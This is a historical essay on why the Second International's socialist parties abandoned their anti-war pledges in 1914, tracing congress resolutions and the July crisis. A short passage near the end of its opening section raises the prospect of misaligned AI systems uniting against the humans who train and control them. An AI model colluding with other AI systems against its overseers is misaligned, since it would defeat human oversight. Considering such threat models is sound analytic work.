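# The collapse of socialist internationalism in August 1914, and what it suggests about solidarity among AI systems

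## The International and the question its collapse raises

On 4 August 1914, a week into the First World War, socialist deputies in the German Reichstag and the French Chamber of Deputies voted for war credits, the loans their governments would use to fight each other. Both parties belonged to the Second International, a federation of socialist and labour parties that delegates from some twenty countries had founded in Paris in 1889. Its congresses had repeatedly condemned wars between capitalist states and had committed member parties to do what they could to prevent them. Within days, most of the parties in the countries at war supported their own governments.

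The German vote astonished people inside the movement. Workers' Liberty's *How working class party was built* (2017) recounts that Lenin, who led the Bolshevik wing of Russian socialism, thought the issue of the German party's newspaper, *Vorwärts*, defending the vote was a forgery. He had some reason for disbelief. German socialist leaders had refused to vote for credits during the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, and several had gone to prison for their politics. *Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD)*, in the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online, reports that the party was still calling for anti-war protests just before the war broke out. On 3 August a clear majority of the party's deputies decided to approve the credits, and the next day all of them voted yes.

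Outsiders had taken the International's work for peace seriously too. Georges Haupt (1972), in *Socialism and the Great War*, the standard study of the International's last years, recalls that it was a candidate for the Nobel Peace Prize in 1913 and that the prize committee held the candidature over to 1914. Police in the European capitals were compiling files on the delegates to its next congress, due to open in Vienna that August. The International claimed it could mobilise five million organised workers against war. Haupt doubts that anyone foresaw 4 August, including Jean Jaurès, the leading French socialist. Jaurès knew the weaknesses of his German comrades, and had told them at the Amsterdam congress of 1904 that their political impotence weighed on all Europe. But he was complaining that they could do little against their state, which is different from predicting that they would vote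 it money.

In November 1914, Karl Kautsky, the SPD's chief theorist and the International's usual arbiter of doctrine, wrote that socialists had deluded themselves in expecting the International to unite the workers of the world during a world war, and that it was not an effective tool in wartime. (*1914—The Collapse of the Second International*, an afterword to an edition of the congress resolutions, reprints the passage.) Whether he was right depends partly on what kind of tool it had been in peacetime.

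### A federation of autonomous parties

The founders of 1889 gave the International no rules, executive, secretariat or name. Journalists and historians later called it the Second International, after the First (1864–1876), which Karl Marx had helped to lead. The First International had elected a council at its founding meeting and had tried to direct the movement from the centre. Braunthal writes in *Problems of the Second International* that its successor could work only as a loose federation of tightly organised national parties. For its first eleven years, the Second International existed only while a congress was sitting, and the host country's party called and paid for each congress.

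In 1900 the delegates set up a standing committee, the International Socialist Bureau (ISB), in Brussels, the capital of neutral Belgium. Each national section sent two members. The Belgians served as its executive, with Émile Vandervelde as president and, from 1905, Camille Huysmans as secretary. The ISB kept the parties in touch with one another, prepared the congresses and made public statements on major issues. It met once a year, and the executive could call extra sessions. Later congresses also gave it the task of coordinating socialist efforts against war.

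The ISB could not give orders. The rules that delegates approved in 1907, which appear in full in *Stuttgart Congress, August 18–24, 1907*, cover admission, dues, the deadline for submitting resolutions (three months before a congress) and each country's share of the vote. A national section had between two and twenty votes, depending on its paying members, its unions and cooperatives, and the political strength of its parties. The ISB could settle an appeal from a party that its own national section had refused to admit, or divide a section's votes when its parties could not agree. No rule let it tell a party how to vote in its own parliament or punish one that ignored a resolution. The French socialist Édouard Vaillant described it in 1910 as "primarily a linking, not a leading organ", and Haupt quotes him with approval. Only a congress could decide for the International as a whole, and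 congresses met years apart. Haupt notes that the ISB did not think of bypassing this rule even in the last days of July 1914, when governments were making decisions by the hour.

The history of May Day suggests how far the International's decisions bound its member parties in practice. The congress of 1889 called on workers everywhere to demonstrate for the eight-hour day on 1 May 1890. The response made the International real to people who had never read a resolution: work stopped in 138 French towns, and some 340,000 people marched in Belgium. But the Germans and the British held their meetings on the following Sunday to avoid a strike. In 1891 the French and the Austrians secured a resolution calling for work to stop on May Day, except where conditions made this impossible. The Germans voted for it and still called no strike. August Bebel, the SPD's leader, told the Zurich congress of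 1893 that a May Day strike would bring a head-on collision with the government, and that if his party wanted such a fight it would choose its own moment. Braunthal records disappointment in Austria and bitterness in France, but no sanction against the Germans, since none existed.

The International's centre of gravity was in Berlin rather than Brussels. James Joll, in *The Second International 1889-1914*, describes the imposition of German doctrines and tactics on the other parties, especially the French, as one of the main themes of its history. The SPD owed this influence to its size. The historian Pierre Broué puts its membership in 1914 at 1,085,905. The official returns in German History in Documents and Images' *Elections to the Reichstag (1890–1912)* show its vote rising from 1.4 million in 1890 to 4.25 million, or 34.8 per cent, in 1912. That gave it 110 of the 397 seats and made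 it the largest party in the house. The trade unions allied with it had more than two million members. They had outgrown the party after 1890, and Steenson, in *Not One Man! Not One Penny!*, his history of the German movement, points out that this gave union leaders considerable influence inside it. He adds that neither the party nor the unions ever won over the whole working class.

French socialism was much smaller as an organized movement. Its rival groups had merged only in 1905, as the French Section of the Workers' International (SFIO). In 1914 the SFIO had 90,725 members, about 1.4 million votes and 103 deputies in a chamber of some six hundred. It had roughly one member for every fifteen voters, while the SPD had one for every four. The main union federation, the General Confederation of Labour (CGT), was far smaller than its German counterpart and insisted on its independence from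 the party. Ugur Cinar and Cinar, two political scientists, argue that the French and German parties could not agree in the International on a binding policy against war because they differed at home in their dependence on voters, their internal structure and their relations with the unions.

The SPD held 110 of 397 seats, too few to block the war credits, and the SFIO was even weaker. A socialist who voted no on 4 August would therefore have refused his consent to the war without stopping it.

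### Why Marxists expected workers to hold together

The expectation that socialists would refuse rested on a Marxist theory of interests, which held that people's place in production shapes what they want from politics. A wage worker in Lille or Essen owns no mine or mill and must sell his labour to somebody who does. Higher wages and shorter hours come largely at the employer's expense. A French miner and a German miner therefore want much the same things, and their own employers and the governments that protect those employers stand in their way. On this view, each miner's conflict with his employer matters more than the border between the two miners.

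Practical experience supported the theory. Capital crossed borders, and an employer facing a strike could bring in foreign labour to break it. The First International had made its name largely by intervening in such disputes. Rother, in *The Socialist International*, mentions a further reason: in several countries, most of all the German Empire, the rest of society did not accept workers as equal members of the nation. This exclusion gave them some reason to look for an identity outside it.

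The argument seemed even stronger when applied to war. The delegates at Stuttgart in 1907 attributed wars mainly to capitalist states competing for markets. Workers had no share in the gains, supplied most of the soldiers and bore most of the burden. The Stuttgart resolution therefore described the working class as "by nature opposed to war". Jaurès told a rally in Brussels on 29 July 1914, two days before his assassination, that the proletariat was a mass of men who collectively loved peace and abhorred war.

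Yet in the same resolution the delegates said that workers' action would succeed better the more unceasing propaganda had prepared people's minds, and they considered it a duty to raise working-class youth in a spirit of brotherhood. This raises the question of why workers would need to be taught to oppose war if they did so by nature. The Stuttgart delegates' answer was that the ruling classes systematically cultivated national prejudice to distract workers from their real interests. That may well be true, but it also meant that the theory could accommodate almost any behaviour, since solidarity confirmed it and a lack of solidarity could be explained by workers having been misled. Before 1914 nothing had forced socialists to ask how much of the solidarity they counted on came from the workers' position and how much from the movement's own teaching.

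The delegates also disagreed about whom that solidarity included. At Stuttgart the American socialist Morris Hillquit proposed a resolution against importing cheap foreign labour, and argued that Chinese workers lagged too far behind to be organised. The congress rejected the resolution after a heated debate. Hillquit, a prominent socialist, regarded Chinese labourers chiefly as competitors, even though they lived by wages just as Belgian workers did.

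### Failure, collapse and the general question

Parliaments had to approve war credits, so each party showed its position publicly when it voted on them. Before 1914 every socialist deputy knew that the International expected him to vote against them. The opposing argument was national defence, the doctrine that socialists may, or even must, defend their country when another state attacks it. During the war, "defencists" were socialists who supported their country's war effort, and "internationalists" were those who opposed the war. Internationalists ranged from pacifists who wanted a negotiated peace to Lenin, who wanted a revolution.

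Haupt draws the most useful distinction, between the International's *failure* to prevent the war and its *collapse*, when most socialists accepted the war and actively supported it. He complains that historians who start from 4 August conflate the two. The failure was plain by 1 August, when Germany and France ordered general mobilisation, and the whole movement felt it as a defeat. The collapse came over the following days, and only a minority saw it as a betrayal at the time.

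The International could have failed to stop the war without collapsing. Socialists in Serbia and Russia were just as powerless to stop it as those in Germany, yet their deputies refused to support it. Rother reports a conjecture in the literature that if the SPD had voted against the war credits or abstained, other parties, particularly the French, might have done the same, and the International might have avoided its split even though the war would have gone on. Nobody can test this. A federation with no power over its members could hardly have been expected to prevail against governments with armies. It is harder to explain why its members then joined the war efforts of governments that they would have called their opponents a month earlier.

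People share a position when they have the same place in a social structure, such as living by wages, whether or not they know it. A tie binds someone to one side of a conflict through dependence, benefit, duty, identification or fear of punishment. The workers of 1914 had both. Bebel had held that Germany, with its incomplete parliamentary system and early welfare state, deserved defending against the Tsar's despotism, and French socialists felt the same about defending their republic against Prussian militarism. The collapse of the International raises the question of when a shared position outweighs such ties. People may not know they share a position, they may know but care more about something else, or they may care about it above all but hold back because they doubt that their counterparts across the border will act. Each of these would produce the same vote on 4 August but call for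 a different explanation. The answer may also differ between the deputies who voted and the millions who had elected them.

Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to ask the same question about AI systems. A system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and a future with many capable systems could contain many misaligned ones, built by competing firms in rival countries. All of them would share a position, since humans train them and can alter them or switch them off. Some writers expect that misaligned systems would therefore unite against humans. Others expect them to divide by owner and nation, much as the socialist parties did, with each system siding with the company that runs it or the state it serves.

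## What the parties promised, 1889 to 1913

*Under the Socialist Banner* (Taber 2021) prints the resolutions of nine congresses the International held between 1889 and 1912. Eight of them passed a resolution on militarism, and the other, at Amsterdam in 1904, addressed the Russo-Japanese War. The delegates blamed capitalism for wars between states and, as Lenin (1908) noted in *Militant Militarism and the Anti-Militarist Tactics of Social Democracy*, for the use of armies against workers at home. They were much less clear about what workers should do about war while capitalism lasted, and they kept returning to the general strike.

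The founding congress of 1889 wanted popular militias to replace standing armies, because it thought a militia could defend a country but hardly invade another. At Brussels in 1891 the Dutch leader Ferdinand Domela Nieuwenhuis went further, proposing that socialists answer any declaration of war by calling on the people to stop work. According to Marxists Internet Archive's *The International and the War*, a history of these debates, only the Dutch and a majority of the French and British delegates, out of sixteen nations, supported him. He lost again at Zurich in 1893.

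At Zurich, Georgi Plekhanov, the founder of Russian Marxism, replied that a strike against war would work only if it broke out with equal force on both sides. Russia had little industry and a weak labour movement, so a strike would disarm the western countries and leave them "at the mercy of the Cossacks". The objection was serious because a strike would do most damage to the country whose workers were best organised and would reward the government that had crushed its own labour movement. Nobody in the next twenty years found a good answer to it. The congress did accept a Belgian addition that pledged socialists in every parliament to vote against military credits.

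### National defence

Plekhanov assumed that western socialists had something to defend. Mulholland (2015), in *‘Marxists of Strict Observance’?*, agrees with Braunthal that few in the International seriously denied the right of national defence. Marx had set a precedent for this view. In 1868 the First International called on workers to strike if their country declared war, a decision he privately called "Belgian stupidity". When France and Prussia went to war two years later, he wrote the General Council's address declaring that the Germans were fighting a war of defence against Napoleon III.

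Friedrich Engels explained the reasoning in a letter to Marx of August 1870. He argued that Germany's national existence was at stake, and that if Germany lost, the struggle to restore it would absorb everything and leave no room for an independent workers' movement. But he wanted German socialists to keep the nation's interests distinct from those of the Prussian dynasty, oppose the annexation of Alsace and Lorraine, and work for an honourable peace as soon as a non-chauvinist republican government took over in Paris. When Napoleon III fell and Bismarck fought on for territory, the German socialists turned against the war. The French socialists moved the other way, from opposing the emperor's war to defending the new republic. The doctrine, as socialists in both countries practised it in 1870, allowed support for a war only as long as it remained defensive.

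Engels applied the same reasoning to the next war. In 1891, as France and Russia were drawing together, he told Bebel that an attack on Germany by Russia and its allies would be above all an attack on the strongest socialist party in Europe, so German socialists would have to fight Russia and any aggressor who helped it. Two weeks later Bebel told his party's congress at Erfurt that if Russia attacked Germany to dismember it, "we shall resist". Nieuwenhuis quoted this speech at Zurich as an example of German chauvinism.

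Jaurès took a similar position in France. He thought that humanity lived in nations, and that workers would lose more than anyone if a conqueror destroyed theirs. His opponent in the French party, Gustave Hervé, held that workers had no country and should answer any war with insurrection, whoever had started it, though by 1914 he supported national defence. Jaurès told the Stuttgart congress that socialists would rather "socialize the fatherland" than destroy it. The French party declared in its own resolution that defence against aggression was an "imperative duty" of the working class, and that a nation under threat had a right to help from workers everywhere. On that principle, German workers would have owed France help if Germany attacked it.

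All this depended on being able to tell who was attacking. At Stuttgart Jaurès proposed, with Bebel's support, that workers should resist their own government if it refused to submit its quarrel to international arbitration, and support it if it offered arbitration and another state attacked it anyway. This test had the advantage that it relied on a government's public actions, so nobody had to guess at its motives.

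Arbitration suited a quarrel between two states, but by then Europe was divided into two alliances. If Austria and Russia fought over Serbia, and Germany and France joined in as their allies, Germany and France would have no dispute of their own to arbitrate, and each could truthfully say that the other's army threatened it. The treaties were partly secret, so in the first days of a war a deputy would know little beyond what his government told him. Engels's case had also depended on which side was more reactionary, not only on who moved first, and German and French socialists sincerely disagreed about that. Mulholland argues that modern war made both distinctions hard to maintain, and he therefore regards the decisions of 1914 as attempts to apply the old doctrine.

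### Stuttgart, 1907

The Stuttgart congress considered four draft resolutions on war. Bebel's, for the SPD, largely restated earlier resolutions. Jaurès and Vaillant wanted to prevent war by every means from parliamentary action to "the general strike and the armed uprising", a formula the SFIO had approved by 1,960 votes to 1,174. Jules Guesde, who led the French minority, opposed any special campaign against militarism. *Motion on militarism and war* (Guesde, 1907) argues that such campaigns drew workers away from the conquest of political power, which alone could remove the cause. Hervé's draft called for insurrection and military disobedience.

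Jaurès attacked the fatalism he found in Bebel's draft. He said that capitalism also tended to lengthen the working day without limit, yet socialists fought for the eight-hour day with some success. He reminded Bebel that in 1905 Bebel himself had recommended a general strike if the government took away the workers' vote, and asked whether the slaughter of French and German workers by one another was a lesser matter.

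Bebel replied by describing the first day of a war. The army would call up six million men, two million of them Social Democrats. "Where, then, would we get the men for a general strike?" Food imports would stop, factories would close, prices would soar, and four million families would be in distress worse than any strike could cause. The crowd would greet a call to strike with derision. He also refused to adopt methods that might in some conditions destroy the party's "very existence". He was surely right about strikes after mobilisation, but perhaps too pessimistic about strikes before it, which was when Jaurès wanted them.

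A subcommittee found a text that both could accept. It worked from Bebel's draft and amendments that Lenin had prepared with Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-born leader of the German left, and Julius Martov, Lenin's Menshevik rival. The resulting text, in *Stuttgart Congress, August 18–24, 1907*, required socialist deputies to fight armaments in peacetime and refuse to fund them. When war threatened, the parties in the countries concerned had to do all they could to prevent it, with the ISB's help, by "the means that appear to them the most effective". If war broke out anyway, they had to work to end it quickly and use the crisis to "hasten the downfall of capitalist class rule".

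Bebel's draft had included the duty to prevent war by whatever means seemed appropriate and to end it quickly. The amendments added the commitment to use a war to bring down capitalism. The subcommittee let each party choose its own means, and the delegates said openly that the International could not lay down "rigid formulas" because conditions differed from country to country.

The congress adopted the resolution unanimously, to long applause. The French were especially enthusiastic and had good reason, since speakers had explained that "the most effective" means might include a general strike. The Germans could also be satisfied, because they were not obliged to call one. No one discussed what the last clause committed the parties to. Back in Paris, Jaurès told a mass meeting that the International had proclaimed two truths, the right of nations to defend their autonomy and the duty of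 workers to prevent war, but he did not mention revolution.

The left noticed how cautious the Germans had been. In *The International Socialist Congress in Stuttgart*, Lenin (1907) quoted a statement from the journal of Clara Zetkin, a leader of the SPD's left wing, that the German delegates had led the opportunists in most of the commissions.

### Copenhagen, 1910, and the strike that nobody decided

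Britain and Germany were racing to build battleships when the next congress met in Copenhagen. Under the main resolution, which the Austrian Karl Renner drafted, deputies were to refuse funds for armaments and demand compulsory arbitration, a treaty limiting navies and an end to secret diplomacy. The delegates repeated word for word the two Stuttgart clauses on imminent and actual war. They added only that, when war threatened, the ISB had to take immediate steps to bring about an agreement on united action among the parties of the countries affected. They did not say what should happen if those parties failed to agree.

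Stultz (1910), in *The Eighth International Socialist Congress*, reports that the French, the British and William Haywood, the American miners' leader, thought this did not go far enough. Keir Hardie, the British Labour leader, and Vaillant moved an amendment that named the general strike as a "particularly effective" means of preventing war, especially in the industries that supplied an army with arms, ammunition and transport. Hardie thought the miners could stop a war by themselves. Vaillant said the motion was meant to prepare for a strike, since one that nobody had organised in advance would fail. World Socialist Movement's *Confusion in Conference* records that he told the committee only socialism could abolish war, "but for that we cannot wait".

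Georg Ledebour, who stood on the left of his party, answered for the Germans that such a resolution would lead the government to outlaw the party and destroy its organisation. The danger was real to people who had lived under Bismarck's anti-socialist law from 1878 to 1890. Oddino Morgari, speaking for the Italians, called the motion suicide. World Socialist Movement's *Socialism and the anti-war campaign*, a polemic from a rival British party, pointed out a weakness on the strike advocates' side, where the British groups most eager for peace supported budgets that paid for war.

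The commission rejected the amendment by 131 votes to 51, with two abstentions, according to *Copenhagen Congress, August 28–September 3, 1910* on the Marxists Internet Archive; the archive's history of the debates gives 119 to 58. To avoid a fight on the congress floor, Vandervelde and others then proposed sending the amendment to the ISB for study and a report to the next congress. Hardie and Vaillant agreed. In a separate resolution on carrying out its decisions, the congress left "the manner and moment" to the national parties but insisted they had a duty to do everything possible.

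The next congress was due to meet in Vienna in 1913. The ISB postponed it to 23 August 1914 because of the Balkan crisis, so the strike question stayed open for four years. Haupt stresses how much people expected from Vienna, where the International was to decide whether to support a simultaneous strike organised across borders.

The French party prepared for the International's Vienna congress, which never met, at a special congress that opened on 14 July 1914. Jaurès argued that the International should call the strike before war broke out, in all the countries involved, and call it off in any country whose government accepted arbitration. Marcel Sembat agreed, provided that the workers on the other side were also ready to strike. Guesde repeated Plekhanov's 1893 argument that the better organised country would be destroyed. Six weeks before the International was due to decide, socialists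 were still disputing the premise of the plan.

### Basel, 1912

In October 1912 Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro went to war with the Ottoman Empire. Austria threatened Serbia, which Russia backed, and a European war seemed close. The ISB called an emergency congress, and some 550 delegates gathered in Basel on 24 November. They marched to the cathedral behind children in white, while the bells rang and thousands filled the squares outside.

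The ISB had drafted a manifesto in advance, and Jaurès, Victor Adler and Hardie approved the French, German and English texts. Marxists Internet Archive's *Basel Congress, November 24–25, 1912* reproduces the manifesto, which opens with the two Stuttgart clauses, unchanged. It added a foreign policy, with a task for each country. Socialists in Austria-Hungary had to oppose any attack on Serbia, and those in Russia had to resist the Tsar's adventures. German, French and British socialists had the most important task, which was to demand that their governments refuse support to either Austria or Russia and stay strictly neutral. The delegates declared that German and French workers did not recognise any obligation under secret treaties to intervene in the Balkans.

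The manifesto forecast the coming war remarkably well, but the delegates did not say what the parties should do if the governments ignored them, and they never mentioned the general strike in it. Vaillant said that the wording did not exclude a strike, and Hardie hoped that workers would use one if politics failed. Adler, whose country was the most likely to start the war, told the congress that whether war came did not, unfortunately, depend on Social Democrats. Dora Montefiore, a British delegate, went home and called the congress a fiasco for failing to make clear to governments that socialists would go as far as direct action.

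### What the wording allowed

The resolutions left parties considerable latitude in the summer of 1914. The table compares several possible courses of action with the resolutions' terms.

| What a party might do | What the congresses had resolved | Within the letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Call no general strike | Each party chooses the means it thinks most effective | Yes |
| Tell its members to obey the call-up | Nothing required refusal, and the congress of 1893 rejected a strike by reservists | Yes |
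| Uphold an attacked nation's right to defend itself | Copenhagen demanded that nations have protection from military attack | Yes |
| Abstain on war credits | Stuttgart: grant no money for armaments. Zurich: vote against military credits | Yes under Stuttgart, no under Zurich |
| Vote for war credits | The same clauses | Only if a war loan does not count as money for armaments |
| Suspend opposition to its government until the war ends | Work for a speedy peace and use the crisis to bring down capitalist rule | No |

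The credits are the hardest case. The Stuttgart and Copenhagen delegates put the refusal of funds in passages about the arms race, and the clause on what to do after war breaks out does not mention money. The SPD could have made a weak argument from this that the ban covered only peacetime budgets. But the delegates made no exception for wartime, when the money would buy the same guns, and at Stuttgart they expressly reaffirmed the resolutions of earlier congresses.

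*1914—The Collapse of the Second International* describes the votes for war credits in August 1914, and Vandervelde's entry into the Belgian government, as "in direct violation of multiple resolutions". That is a fair description of the votes, though the resolutions are less explicit than it suggests. The charge is strongest against parties that went on to agree to political truces with their own governments. A socialist who supported the war could claim that victory was the quickest way to end it, but he could not claim that he was using the crisis to overthrow capitalism. The Stuttgart congress had adopted the clause calling for this without discussing it. Later critics often blamed the parties for failing to strike, but the parties had not promised to do so.

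### Successes, failures and threats

Socialists had some grounds for thinking that vague pledges would be enough. In the Stuttgart resolution, the delegates listed their successes, the best of which was in Sweden. When Norway declared its independence in 1905, Swedish workers mobilised on a large scale against an attack, and there was no war. This is good evidence because the workers were opposing their own government, which would have had to start the war. Other items on the list are weaker. British and French trade unions reached their understanding only after the Fashoda crisis of 1898, a colonial confrontation on the Nile. During the first Moroccan crisis, in 1905, the SPD invited Jaurès to speak in Berlin, but the German chancellor forbade it.

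A second crisis over Morocco followed in 1911, when Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir, and the governments settled again. Haupt's account of the Moroccan question mostly covers differences between the French and German parties inside the ISB. Huysmans nevertheless claimed in October 1912 that socialism alone had worked for peace in the Balkans, as it had over Morocco and in the war between Italy and Turkey. The delegates at Basel credited socialist cooperation with helping to save world peace.

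They may have been right, but the crises could not prove it, because in each of them at least some of the great powers had their own reasons to hold back. Russia had not recovered from its defeat by Japan when it gave way over Bosnia in 1909, and in 1912 the powers restrained Austria. Nobody could tell how far the socialists' demonstrations had influenced the governments' decisions to keep the peace, and only a crisis in which the governments were willing to fight could have settled the question.

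In September 1911 Italy attacked Ottoman Libya. Italy was plainly the aggressor, so its socialists had no reason to hesitate under the doctrine of national defence. The Italian socialists and trade unions called a twenty-four-hour general strike, which the party announced as a "dignified protest with folded arms". According to Mulholland, the moderate leaders were afraid of provoking the government and acted only because the radical rank and file forced them to. The strike made little impression, and the war lasted a year.

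Mulholland collects the views of several historians who have concluded that the threats were never plans. Kevin Callahan thinks the International staged huge demonstrations around simple demands to make the great powers hesitate. Douglas Newton says the British advocates of a strike hoped to scare the ruling elites into peace. Paul Miller finds that the French left exaggerated its opposition to war to keep some influence over its government, and Susan Milner calls the revolutionary pacifism of the French syndicalists an "elaborate bluff".

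The Basel manifesto supports this reading. In it the delegates called the rulers' fear of revolution "an essential guarantee of peace", and they reminded governments that the war of 1870 had led to the Paris Commune and the war with Japan to the Russian revolution of 1905. Jaurès told the congress that peoples might work out how much less a revolution would harm them than a war. The rulers' fear was real. Jean de Bloch's treatise of 1898, which warned that a general war could easily set off a revolution, had many readers among the European elite and probably influenced the Tsar's decision to call the first Hague peace conference.

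Vagueness helps a bluff because it leaves the other side to imagine the worst, but the German socialists kept saying openly what they could not do. Bebel told a congress in Germany that his party could not strike against a mobilisation, and the proceedings appeared in print in Berlin the same year. Ledebour said much the same at Copenhagen. The German government could therefore learn from public statements how little it had to fear from a strike. The people most likely to believe in one were members of the other socialist parties, and the French party's debates show that its members were counting on it.

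Preventing war seemed less urgent after 1912. Bebel, who died in August 1913, had written to Adler in October 1912 that the next year would probably bring a European war, and it did not. Haupt finds that from 1913 the analysis behind the Basel manifesto lost ground inside the International as its leaders became more hopeful about peace, and that the Vienna congress was meant to revise that analysis. He calls the détente of 1914 an illusion. When the French socialists met in July 1914 to debate the general strike, they discussed a war between France and Germany, but nobody asked what they should do if Germany fought Russia first and France joined because of its alliance with Russia.

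## From the ultimatum to mobilisation, 23 July to 1 August 1914

In mid-July 1914 many of the International's leaders were on holiday or about to leave. Victor Adler was at the spa of Bad Nauheim, Friedrich Ebert, joint chairman of the SPD, was on the island of Rügen, and Kautsky was preparing for a trip to Rome. An assassin had killed the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo on 28 June, but the ISB was busy trying to reconcile the Russian factions. Haupt, who worked through the ISB's correspondence, found no concern there about the quarrel between Austria and Serbia.

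Friedrich Adler, Victor's son and the secretary of the Austrian party, was the first to worry. On 21 July he began to doubt that the International could still meet in Vienna. The censor had already cut every mention of the Hardie–Vaillant strike proposal from his party newspaper's report on the French congress. On 23 July he persuaded his colleagues to move the International's congress abroad, although most of them, especially Renner, refused to believe that war was possible. Three hours later Austria delivered its ultimatum to Serbia.

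### A local war, 23 to 26 July

Kautsky wrote to Victor Adler that the ultimatum amounted to a declaration of war, by which he meant a local war between Austria and Serbia. Most of the SPD executive thought even this too pessimistic. Yet on 25 July the executive published a manifesto warning of a general war and protesting against the "criminal activities of the warmongers" (translation from the World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, 2014). It also called on the German government to use its influence with Austria, so the party was treating Berlin as a possible peacemaker from the start. The Austrian socialists issued an appeal the same day, but they did not say that they would or could resist a war.

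This confidence was mistaken but understandable, because diplomacy had settled the Balkan crises of 1909 and 1912. The party's radicals were no more alarmed than its moderates. Julian Karski, a leader of the German left, studied the stock exchange prices of 23 July and concluded that there was no serious danger of war.

Huysmans telegraphed the ISB's executive on 24 July to ask whether he should call a full meeting. One Belgian colleague advised him to wait a day for better news. Vandervelde, on holiday in England, agreed to a meeting if Adler did. On 25 July Jaurès replied from Lyons that Huysmans should convene the Bureau urgently. Adler thought a meeting almost inevitable, but mainly because someone had to approve the new venue for the congress. On 26 July Huysmans summoned the delegates to Brussels for the 29th.

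Two of the people Huysmans consulted saw that the parties had nothing ready. Vaillant told him on 26 July that the International was unprepared for "active and effective intervention". Ebert favoured a meeting but asked on 27 July what it could do besides issue another manifesto, since they could hardly repeat Basel. Huysmans and his correspondents could still have used those days to ask each party what it would do if Russia mobilised or if Germany entered the war. The letters about the meeting that he sent and received between 25 and 28 July deal only with the congress and with hearing a report from the Austrians.

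### The demonstrations

In Paris the unions acted before the party. On 26 July the CGT's newspaper, *La Bataille syndicaliste*, reprinted a 1911 resolution calling on workers to answer any declaration of war with a revolutionary general strike. The next evening it called them onto the boulevards, in reply to crowds who had marched there shouting "On to Berlin!" In *France*, Rosmer (1936), a revolutionary syndicalist who lived through that week, describes police cordons that split the workers into separate demonstrations in each street. The newspaper, which had called the demonstration, guessed that night that a hundred thousand or two hundred thousand people had come, but asked who could count them.

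The German protests peaked on 28 July, the day Austria declared war on Serbia. The SPD had announced meetings across the country for that day, 27 of them in Berlin. Wegner notes that the political right demanded bans and often got them. He also reports that 37,000 people, by the organisers' count, protested against the war at a trade union festival in Leipzig at the end of July.

The Deutsches Historisches Museum puts the number of anti-war demonstrators across Germany at more than 500,000, while the World Socialist Web Site (2014), in an article that draws on the historian Oliver Janz, gives about 750,000 for the last week of July. Janz thinks that no other country had more people demonstrating against the war.

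The figures for Berlin are less reliable still. The same article puts between 100,000 and 200,000 people in Treptow Park on 28 July alone. But that night Otto Braun of the SPD executive telegraphed a report of the day to Haase in Brussels, and the surviving summaries of his telegram mention 27 crowded meetings and street processions but no single gathering of that size. In his narrative, Haupt says Braun reported 100,000 demonstrators on Unter den Linden, in the city centre. The notes of the Swiss delegate Robert Grimm, which Haupt prints in his appendix, give the number as 10,000. The larger number is probably a mistake. Even on the lowest estimates, these were very large protests, and they encouraged socialists abroad. Rosmer had been disappointed by the Germans' reluctance to act, but on 30 July he wrote to a friend that they had now acted and that the French had done no more.

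The demonstrators were asking for peace, but few accused their own rulers of preparing for war. *1914—The Collapse of the Second International* attributes this to the socialist leaders' belief that their governments wanted peace. On 27 July the SFIO's executive adopted a manifesto in which Jaurès declared that the French government was "most sincerely anxious" to reduce the danger. He asked it to restrain Russia, just as the SPD was asking Berlin to restrain Austria. He saw the two requests as parts of a single policy. But if war came anyway, each party would already have told its members that their own government had tried to prevent it.

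### Legien and Jouhaux

A general strike in both countries would have needed the unions. On 27 July Carl Legien, who led the German unions, and Léon Jouhaux, general secretary of the CGT, both happened to be in Brussels for a Belgian trade union congress. As French syndicalists remembered it, according to Andreytchine (1920) in *Revolutionary Syndicalism in France Still Alive*, the CGT tried to get a definite promise of a general strike from Legien and the other German leaders, and was bitterly disappointed.

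Haupt finds the reports of the encounter brief, confused and contradictory, and thinks it may have been only an informal conversation over a meal. But he accepts that Legien, a lifelong opponent of the general strike, said that if war came, the Germans would defend themselves. Legien spoke for the unions, which were on the right of the German movement, and had no authority to answer for the SPD, so many French historians go too far when they conclude from his remark that the German socialists refused to act jointly with the French. Still, a strike was impossible without the unions, so his answer mattered more than any resolution the party might have passed.

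The CGT did not press Legien afterwards. When he telegraphed to ask for its view of the crisis, Jouhaux replied that the French unions were resolutely against war and wanted workers everywhere to put pressure on their governments to keep the conflict local. Jouhaux did not mention a strike in the telegram, which Rosmer reproduces, although the CGT's newspaper had called for one on 26 July.

### The last session of the ISB, 29 and 30 July

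About thirty delegates met on the morning of 29 July on the sixth floor of the Maison du Peuple, the Belgian party's headquarters in Brussels, and kept the press out. For fifty years historians had to rely on memoirs that participants wrote after the war had changed what they wanted to remember. Haupt then found the official record among the ISB's papers. Huysmans had put this condensed text together in haste, and Haupt checks it against Grimm's notes and a report that the Spanish delegate, Antonio Fabra-Ribas, wrote a month after the meeting.

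Delegates reported in the order the crisis had reached their countries, so Victor Adler spoke first. He said Austria was at war and his party was defenceless. Demonstrators would risk their lives, and the courts would try anyone who refused to work under martial law. He called talk of strikes "mere fantasies". The party could lose its press, its organisation and thirty years' work without any political result. He hoped the war would stay local and the Austrians would be its only victims, though he admitted this might mean believing in a miracle. Antonín Němec, for the Czechs, said his party and the German-speaking Austrians had both considered a general strike and rejected it for the same reason. According to Grimm, he added that the authorities had already taken the party's car and its cooperative mill.

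The speech dismayed the room. Adler was the most accurate forecaster present, but his colleagues treated his forecast as a failure of nerve. According to Fabra-Ribas, Rosa Luxemburg was outraged and wanted others to answer it with examples of what socialists had done against earlier wars. Haase said later in the day that the Austrians were wrong to be so passive. Bruce Glasier, a British delegate, thought they should have offered to sacrifice their property and do their duty. Adler replied that the organisation was the movement's weapon, not property, and that he did not want to lay it down before using it for the International.

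Hugo Haase, who shared the SPD's chairmanship with Ebert, was much more encouraging. He read out Braun's telegram about the Berlin protests and promised that his party would step up its demonstrations. He thought Germany's ruling class and big industrialists opposed war. But he also said that if Russia intervened, "Germany must also intervene". The record does not show whether he was predicting his government's response or agreeing with it. But that evening he told a public rally that German workers said Germany must stay out even if Russia went in. Over lunch he had told the French socialist Charles Rappoport that the choice would be simple if France were the only enemy, but that the Russian knout was to Germans what the Prussian boot was to the French. Haase was on the left of his party's leadership and sincerely opposed war, but he too had not settled what he would do if the enemy was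 the Tsar.

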